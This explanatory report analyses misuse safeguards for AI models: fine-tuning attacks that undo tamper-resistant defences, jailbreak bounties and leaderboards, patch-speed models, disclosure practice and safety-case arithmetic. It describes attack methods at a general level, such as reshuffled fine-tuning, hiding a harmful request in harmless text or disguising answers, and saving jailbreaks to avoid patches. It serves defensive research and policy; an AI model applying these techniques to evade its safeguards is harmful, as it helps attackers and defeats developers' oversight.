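Tamper-resistant training tries to make the protection survive fine-tuning. A well-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. To restrict knowledge about weapons, TAR first scrambles the model's internal processing of text on the subject. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the original weights so that the model stays safe after each attack. With θ for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack a, the developer looks for:

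**min over θ of (average over simulated attacks of H(a(θ)) + λ × C(θ))**

H measures how harmful the attacked model is, C measures how much ordinary ability the released model has lost, and λ sets the balance between them. Like adversarial training for images, this method takes the attacker's response into account. But it minimises the average harm over a chosen set of attacks, while a real attacker will look for the most harmful one, including attacks outside the set. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguard survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

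### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. RepNoise's designers had reported that it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their test always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst run made the model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

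TAR failed in much the same way. The protected model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the score expected from guessing. The designers had reported that two of their attacks left the score there and a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored over 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

TAR's designers tested 28 attacks and reported the average result. Most of the attacks were variations on one method. Two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and largely defeated TAR, but they made up 2/28 of the average. An attacker who can copy the weights and try every method will use the one that works, so TAR's worst result is the relevant one.

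Neither defence seems to have removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered its knowledge of dangerous biology after training on ordinary biology text that the designers had meant it to retain. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked mainly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. The image defences that hid their gradients had a similar weakness.

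Attackers may not need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that methods that need fewer resources raised attack success rates against TAR and a similar defence from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Attackers who train for longer

The developer chooses a defence before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in *A Few Steps Further*. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three speeds. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, and harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

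An increase occurred in every run, but the smallest was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end.

The attacker also wants the model to keep working, but some attacks damaged it. The table shows four runs at the fastest speed. Capability is the average score on four sets of general multiple-choice questions.

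| Defence and model | Harmfulness after attack | Capability at release | Capability after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Under 0.07 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA did best. The attack on Qwen3 left a model that did little better than guessing, so the attacker gained little. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low throughout, but the developer would have had to release a much weaker model than the undefended Zephyr, which had a capability of 0.664. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and point out that even their longest attack was limited, so it is unknown whether VAA would have held for ten times as many steps.

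### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. The attacker then has to teach the model something new, which takes more data and computation than restoring something it has already learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The stricter of two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The other used a classifier to check some of these documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

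The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a defence that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text. Filtering can therefore also protect users who might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident while adapting a model to their own work.

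Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little if the attacker could have read the same passages. This is more reassuring about a single fact than about a long project in which the model helps to combine many documents. The tests also used questions to measure knowledge, so they didn't show whether anybody could build a weapon.

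Other studies support filtering but disagree about the size of its advantage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared filtering with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. For the largest models, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after filtering out individual words as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering out whole documents. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover the knowledge, so results from small models may overstate how well filtering would protect a large one.

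Filtering also depends on correctly identifying the dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines the unwanted knowledge to certain weights, which the developer deletes before release. Undoing this took as many steps as undoing strict filtering, but the method slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can use the excluded text during training to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject later.

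### What the developer can claim at release

Qi and colleagues suggest following the makers of safes, who state what attack a safe has withstood rather than calling it unbreakable. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough time for a guard to arrive. No guard will stop someone attacking a downloaded model, so the developer has to choose an attack budget for the defence to withstand that is large enough to put off the attackers it is worried about.

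Published tests use small attack budgets. The main attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. It used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training. The text and the expertise to use it would cost more, but the result doesn't justify a claim that the models would resist a well-funded laboratory. A developer releasing such a model could say that the model resisted relearning the excluded material from 300 million tokens of relevant text, using the fine-tuning methods known in 2025. The developer should add that the claim doesn't cover users who supply the information themselves.

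The date matters because attacks get cheaper. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that tamper resistance largely comes down to raising the attacker's costs if AI can help with the engineering. Suppose that the cheapest known attack costs K today, that this cost halves every h years, and that the attacker can spend B. The protection then lasts for:

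**h × log₂(K / B) years**

If an attack costs $100,000, the attacker has $10,000 and costs halve every year, the attacker can afford the attack after about 3.3 years. Making the attack ten times more expensive would add another 3.3 years. These figures are illustrative, and assuming a steady decline is optimistic because a new method can suddenly cut the cost. The developer can then withdraw its robustness claim but cannot recall the released model.

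A safeguard doesn't have to last forever if the attacker will soon be able to get the same help elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones in 2025. Once somebody releases a more capable model without the safeguard, an attacker gains little by breaking the older one. But this shows only that the older model adds little further risk. If every developer reasons this way, the danger can still grow with each release.

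A developer can make a firmer claim by assuming that the safeguards will fail. It would remove them, fine-tune the model as an attacker might, and measure what the model can then do. If the model is still too weak to help with serious harm, the case for release doesn't depend on the safeguards, though it still depends on how well the developer imitated an attacker. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little evidence in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were testing their models this way in 2025.

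## How fast hosted AI services can respond to attacks

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards after release, ban users or switch the model off. Whether it gets the last move depends on how quickly it acts compared with its attackers.

### Update speed and the order of moves

When two sides keep adapting to each other, the slower one ends up leading. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues proved a version of this in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021). In their model, a decision-maker runs an automated system, such as a spam filter or a credit score, and people change their behaviour to get better results from it. Most earlier research assumed that people respond to each new version instantly and perfectly, which makes the decision-maker the leader. Their model instead lets people learn gradually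 and lets the decision-maker choose how often to update the system.

If a spam filter stays the same for many months, its owner leads and the spammers follow, as in the earlier examples. Now suppose the owner retrains the filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. An email written to beat Monday morning's filter will spend most of the week facing filters trained on that email. The spammers do better to choose emails that still work after the filter adjusts to them, so the spammers now lead.

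Write θ for the filter, μ for the spammers' choice of emails, L(μ, θ) for the owner's loss and R(μ, θ) for the spammers' loss. The game has two Stackelberg equilibria, depending on who leads:

**Owner leads: min over θ of L(spammers' best response to θ, θ)**

**Spammers lead: min over μ of R(μ, owner's best response to μ)**

Informally, the theorem is that repeated play converges to the first equilibrium if the owner updates much more slowly than the spammers, and to the second if the owner updates much faster. The faster side has time to reach its best response between the slower side's updates, so the slower side does best by planning for that response. Zrnic and colleagues call the slow owner proactive and the fast one reactive. A company that patches monthly against attackers who adapt daily is proactive in this sense, even if it writes every patch in reaction to an attack.

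In a zero-sum game, the minimax inequality means the owner never does worse by following. Zrnic and colleagues also found games with mixed interests in which both sides prefer the owner to follow. For example, suppose a lender uses a score to predict how reliably people repay, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2 points. If the lender leads, everyone inflates by 2 points, and the lender gives the score only a fifth of its proper weight. If the applicants lead, they inflate by only 1 point, because the lender would respond to anything more by trusting the score even less. With the simplest numbers in the researchers' equations, the applicants then gain 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the lender's loss from the manipulation falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

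People who find a jailbreak may show similar restraint, using it rarely so that nobody notices and patches it.

### Attackers who don't fit the model

The theorem assumes that the population adapts on a fixed schedule that the decision-maker can observe. Zrnic and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose their timing strategically, in which case the two sides would first compete over who moves when. An attacker can easily choose when to act, for example by finding a jailbreak in March and saving it until June.

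The theorem also assumes "no-regret" learning, meaning that people's average results approach those of the best single choice in hindsight. This is reasonable for spammers, who send millions of emails and care about the average, but not for someone who needs only one set of weapon instructions, because a later patch can't take them back. Attackers also may not learn gradually, since they can share a jailbreak overnight.

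The result also describes long-run behavior. The researchers' simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, with the faster side making 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side. An AI company will never go through that many rounds of patches, though its safeguards may stabilize sooner.

People can exploit a fast response if they can predict it. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on. Someone could similarly flood a chatbot with harmless messages that resemble attacks, hoping an automatic patch would block ordinary users.

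### From detection to patch

A company has to take several steps between an attacker's first success and the end of the jailbreak's useful life.

| Step | Possible causes of delay |
|---|---|
| Detect the jailbreak | The conversation looked harmless to the filters |
| Reproduce it | The report includes the model's answers but not the method, or nobody available can judge whether the answers are dangerous |
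| Write a patch | The weakness lies in the design of the filter, so new training examples don't fix it |
| Test the patch | The company has to check that harmless requests still get answers |
| Deploy it | Several products and model versions need the change |
| Ban accounts | Attackers open new accounts, and some of the people involved may be honest researchers |

Detection is probably the hardest step to speed up, because a jailbreak that works has already got past the real-time filters. Companies can look for the failed attempts that usually come first, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the filters. Slower checks of finished conversations may also catch what the filters missed. An attacker who develops a jailbreak on another company's model and then brings it over leaves fewer traces.

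A hasty patch can make the product worse for everyone, so patches need testing, which takes time. Before relying on a new set of filters, Anthropic ran them on live traffic throughout December 2025 to measure how often they would refuse requests. A small patch shouldn't need a month of testing, but the company still has to run some version of this check.

The steps don't have to happen in order. A company can ban an account within minutes of detecting a jailbreak and write the patch later. It can also withdraw the model, which stops every jailbreak at once but cuts off all other users. In June 2026 the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) attributes this in one place to an alleged jailbreak that worked on a narrow range of cyber requests, and in another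 to the model's cyber capabilities. If the jailbreak was the reason, the government imposed the most drastic response available to a safeguard failure.

### A model of patch delay

A simple model shows how much speed matters. Suppose that attackers find usable jailbreaks at random times, once every 30 days on average, and that each one works for d days before the company blocks it. A jailbreak is live today only if somebody found it in the last d days. On average, attackers find d/30 jailbreaks in a period of that length. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that they found none is exp(−d/30), so at least one jailbreak is live for this share of the time:

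**1 − exp(−d/30)**

| Days each jailbreak lasts | Share of time with at least one live |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 30 | 63% |
| 90 | 95% |

Response time runs from the attacker's first success, so it includes the time the company takes to detect the attack. If detection takes 25 days and patching takes 5, cutting patching to 1 day only lowers the share from 63% to 58%. Cutting detection to 5 days instead lowers it to 28%.

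If jailbreaks last for different lengths of time, d is their average duration, so one that nobody notices can outweigh many quick patches. Suppose a company blocks nine jailbreaks in a day each but misses the tenth for 291 days. The average duration is then 30 days, and at least one jailbreak is live 63% of the time.

Fast patching is less effective against attackers who can wait for a new jailbreak. In this model, there is a 95% chance that somebody finds one within 90 days, regardless of how quickly the company blocks it afterward. An attacker who is ready to use it immediately only needs it to work long enough to get the answers.

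These figures are illustrative, because companies publish little about how long their fixes take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly companies respond, and want an independent body to publish how long fixes take for each AI model. The model used here also assumes that patches don't make the next jailbreak harder to find, which is too pessimistic if a patch blocks a whole family of attacks.

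### Learning from one example

A patch that blocks only the exact wording of a jailbreak achieves little, since an attacker can reword it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defender could block a whole family of similar jailbreaks after seeing one example. The paper proposed this approach as an alternative to fixed defences, some of which attackers had broken within hours of release.

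The researchers used six families of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two smaller models. For each family, they had a language model write 1,000 imitations of an example attack, aimed at different harmful requests. They then trained a filter on the imitations and on ordinary messages. With one example from each family, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. Against modified versions, such as a request written in a different code, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15. The filter only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

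Most of this improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the same filter on the original examples alone, both kinds of attack succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

These results suggest that patching can be quick, but Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a defender needs, not how long patching takes. They also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which leaves out much of the detection problem. They chose the modified attacks in advance, so no attacker adapted to the updated filter. They acknowledge that people who know how the patches work may be able to design attacks around them.

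### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to be updated. These filters are trained on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the rules and generate more examples, according to the technical paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In the first version, one filter checked the user's messages and another checked the model's answers.

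Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four people did on the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000.

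Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged all week, so the demo shows how long a fixed defence lasted against a motivated crowd. Patching during the week would probably have made the attackers' task harder. On the other hand, participants got automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough to count, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. A company therefore can't work out from the five days how fast it needs to patch, though the result suggests that monthly patches would be too slow against a crowd like this one.

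Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Further testing revealed two weaknesses in filtering questions and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks the answer together with the question, followed by two versions that use less compute. The last version first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger filter.

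The table shows how each system performed against paid attackers. A high-risk jailbreak gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The next column counts the jailbreaks that worked on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Worked on all eight | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
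| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the numbers are too small to be sure. At the two-stage filter's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks, so finding one is unsurprising. Even at the rate for separate filters, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The fall in running cost is much clearer, and it matters for security because a company is more likely to keep a filter running on all its traffic if it is cheap.

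Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Hours to a jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known attack, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests used requests about biological misuse. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

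Progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but ten minutes for other harmful ones. He attributed the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. He also warned that attackers had improved whenever defenders did. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

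Seven hours is a large improvement, but its value depends on how quickly the company blocks each jailbreak. Suppose an attacker works around the clock and needs seven hours to find each one. If the company takes a week to block each jailbreak, the attacker has a working one about 96% of the time. If the company takes an hour, the figure is about 13%, even though the safeguards are just as hard to break.

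### Dollars to a jailbreak

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the price of jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. An experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. This is looser than Anthropic's standard, which required answers to every question.

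| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The figures above $14,000 are estimated minimums, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak for those two models. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

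The test was also static. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies because these cost more to run. They note that such attacks can work well against the most robust models. At the start of August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard's zero for that model therefore shows only that it resisted a large set of common attacks.

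Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer evidently improved the defences for biology between releases but not those for the other areas, although the tests don't show whether it was responding to particular attacks.

### An old jailbreak on a new model

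A company's ability to respond to attacks helps only if the company uses it. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. The attack took about 15 minutes of effort.

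DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, but DeepSeek could still have trained it against the old jailbreak before release or put a filter on its own service. The researchers don't say whether anyone had reported the jailbreak to DeepSeek, but it was public, so the company could have found it without a report, and it had a chance to respond when it released the new model. In Zrnic and colleagues' terms, DeepSeek could have updated quickly but behaved like a slow leader.

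### Reporting a jailbreak

Outside researchers could shorten the detection step by telling companies what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most companies make this difficult. They have an interest in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but they give specific examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

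As of August 2026, according to the article, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both used bounty programmes that researchers had to be accepted into. Participants signed agreements not to discuss their findings, even after a fix, unless the company consented. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google had argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a company can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this, at least for known families of attack.

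Keeping a working jailbreak secret until it is fixed is sensible, because publishing it gives it to everyone. FAR.AI withheld the details of its successful attacks when it published its July 2026 results. It had first sent the full report to the companies, and offered it to governments and established security researchers on request. But secrecy without a time limit can leave other companies' models vulnerable after the first company patches its own, because many jailbreaks work on several companies' models and a researcher bound by one company's agreement may not be free to warn the others.

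Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 avoids some of these problems. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent organisation to handle reports for the whole industry. It would pass each report to every affected company, allow a limited time for fixes and then let the researcher publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

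### Deterrence and irreversible harm

Some attackers will give up if jailbreaks take long enough to find and stop working soon enough. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to notice and ban the attacker. Davies describes universal jailbreaks as useful for harmful projects that need many exchanges with a model, and a quick patch can interrupt such a project. If a jailbreak lasts six days and attackers find a new one every 30 days on average, someone who needs continuous help has about an 18% chance of getting a replacement before the first one stops working.

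Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises that attackers had used on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, but 32% with one and 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so companies probably shouldn't rely on it.

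Even temporary protection can be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it. Strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen this period, giving governments and companies more time to prepare.

The opposing view is that these arguments apply to ordinary misuse but fail for the worst cases. Peng and colleagues themselves warn against relying only on rapid response if a single answer could directly cause great harm. Cutting off access after a day stops a fraudster, but not somebody who has already copied a complete set of weapon instructions. Cost is also a weak deterrent for a well-funded group, and even an ordinary criminal could recover the $14,000 cost of a jailbreak by selling it to 100 people for $140 each. An attacker stopped by one company can also try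 another, so money spent defending the best-defended model may do little while a similarly capable one costs $58 to break.

How much harm a fast patch prevents depends mostly on how much help the attacker still needs after the first success. If the project requires months of troubleshooting, a company that patches within days can prevent most of the harm. If eight answers are enough, an attacker can copy them in minutes, and patching the next day rather than the next month makes almost no difference. In that case, the company has to prevent the first success with safeguards that are in place before the attack.

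## Safety cases and the wording of robustness claims

A company that relies on safeguards has to convince other people that they are good enough. A regulator who hears that experts needed seven hours to find a jailbreak still doesn't know who might attack, what they would gain or how soon the company would stop them. A safety case combines these points in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries such as carmaking and healthcare later adopted them.

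The argument is a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top. The developer divides this claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing until evidence can support each claim directly. For example, the claim that a lift is safe might depend on the cable holding ten times the maximum load and on the brake working if the cable snaps. Engineers show the first with a load test and the second with a drop test. If the drop test fails, anyone can see which claims above it have lost their support.

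Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. Unlike an aircraft maker's test of propellers against bird strikes, a safety case for misuse safeguards has to allow for attackers who study the test results before choosing where to attack.

### From red-team hours to risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a case for an imaginary company. Its chatbot could help somebody cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that the chatbot doesn't increase the risk of a certain kind of harm by more than a threshold T, such as a number of expected deaths per year. It depends on three sub-claims:

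1. The chatbot could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
2. The safeguards and the company's policies keep the risk from that route below T.
3. The company will keep the safeguards in place.

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Experts first write a set of harmful requests like those a novice would need to make. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. Its members can reword the requests, attempt them in any order and buy jailbreaks on the black market with a novice's budget. The company records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes.

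The company tells red team members when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty, because actually banning their accounts would keep interrupting the search. A second team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite identity checks, and this time determines the size of the penalty. The company combines all the results into an estimate of E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

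An "uplift model" converts this time into risk. Suppose a novice with an unprotected chatbot makes Q useful requests a day, and so needs r/Q days to make r requests. With p for the chance of success after a given time, Clymer and colleagues assume that:

**p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)**

The safeguards delay the novice without otherwise changing the outcome. How much this reduces risk depends on how many novices give up first. With *a* for the number of attempts per year, D for the expected damage from a successful one and f(t) for the distribution of the time novices will spend, the yearly risk is:

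**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

The company calculates R with the safeguarded chatbot and with no chatbot, and compares the difference with T.

Suppose that ten novices try each year and that each has a 10% chance of success if they continue for long enough. They need to continue for 300 days without a chatbot or 60 days with an unprotected one. Evading a chatbot's safeguards adds 90 days.

| | Days needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
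|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 300 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 150 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Unprotected chatbot | 60 | 50% | 0.50 |

The chatbot adds 0.08 successes a year with safeguards and 0.48 without them. If 20% of novices, rather than 10%, would spend 150 days trying, the figure with safeguards rises to 0.18, and nobody has good data on how persistent such people are. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it is an attempt at a problem that researchers at Google DeepMind had left open a month earlier. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that red teams can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

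### The role of response time

Safeguards may become less effective after release because many more people will be looking for jailbreaks and can share what they find. The imaginary company therefore keeps its red team working and retrains its filters every day. If it expects risk to exceed T, it promises to correct the problem within a month by restricting access if necessary.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. Risk rose quickly, then settled at a higher level. In their example, risk took three months to exceed T.

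That leaves two months for the company to notice the problem, if the one-month limit starts when the company identifies it. The main claim is worded this way, but in a footnote the month includes detection. In the simulated example, a jailbreak that stayed secret for more than two months could push risk above T even if the company kept all its promises.

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily and say that a real company would have to justify its own figure. They also acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen within days.

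### Premises about who moves last

Several premises of the case are assumptions about the order of moves.

| Premise | Order of moves it assumes | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team members are more skilled than novices and know at least as much about the safeguards | Testers choose their attacks after the safeguards are in place, as real attackers will | Novices copy an expert's jailbreak or use better tools than existed during the test |
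| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | Attackers plan their project before learning about the safeguards | Attackers change the project to avoid the filters |
| Attempts are spread evenly over time, and a new jailbreak doesn't change this | Attackers don't wait for the safeguards to fail | Many people start when a jailbreak becomes public |
| Daily patching removes a jailbreak before a novice gets much use from it | The company moves last within a day | Nobody notices the jailbreak, or a novice can use more than three answers a day |
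| The company fixes serious problems within a month | The company moves last within the length of a project | Detection is slow or the harm is quick |
| The safeguards stay in place | The company doesn't undo its own move | Some users reach the model without filters |

The safety case also depends on premises unrelated to the order of moves, and it could fail if one of them is false. For example, the chatbot might also help trained scientists, the experts might have written unrepresentative requests, or the model might behave differently in tests than in use.

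Much of the evidence in the case is expert assessment, which may come from very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's finding that one of its models couldn't replace the specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with the finding but noted that it may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

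### What a thousand failed attacks show

A developer might hope to avoid all this modelling by running a large test in which every attack fails. Suppose a tester draws n attacks at random, and each has an independent chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives:

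**p ≤ 3/n, approximately**

If 1,000 attacks are tried and all fail, the success rate is below about 0.3%. But this bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test.

Timm and colleagues, for example, tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, drawn from more than 100 million valid ones, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If 0.1% of the valid combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would be more than 100,000 of them, and a test of this size would still miss them all about 37% of the time.

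An attacker also doesn't have to choose at random. When an experienced attacker combined the same techniques, the results were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The bound carries over to another attacker only if that person's choices resemble the tester's. If the attacker is never more than k times as likely as the tester to use any given attack, then:

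**attacker's success rate ≤ k × 3/n**

With 1,000 failed attacks and k = 10, the limit is 3%. Once k reaches about 333, the limit is 100% and the test gives no guarantee. Security depends on the best attack the attacker can find, but the test estimates an average over attacks. An attacker who has found one combination that works, and always uses it, is roughly 100 million times as likely to choose it as the tester was, so k is far above 333.

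The experienced attacker's failure against the two strongest models is better evidence, but one person chose those combinations without tuning them to any particular model.

The bound is weak even against an attacker who draws attempts exactly as the tester did. With a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To limit that attacker's chance to 1%, the tester would need to see about 300,000 failures in a row.

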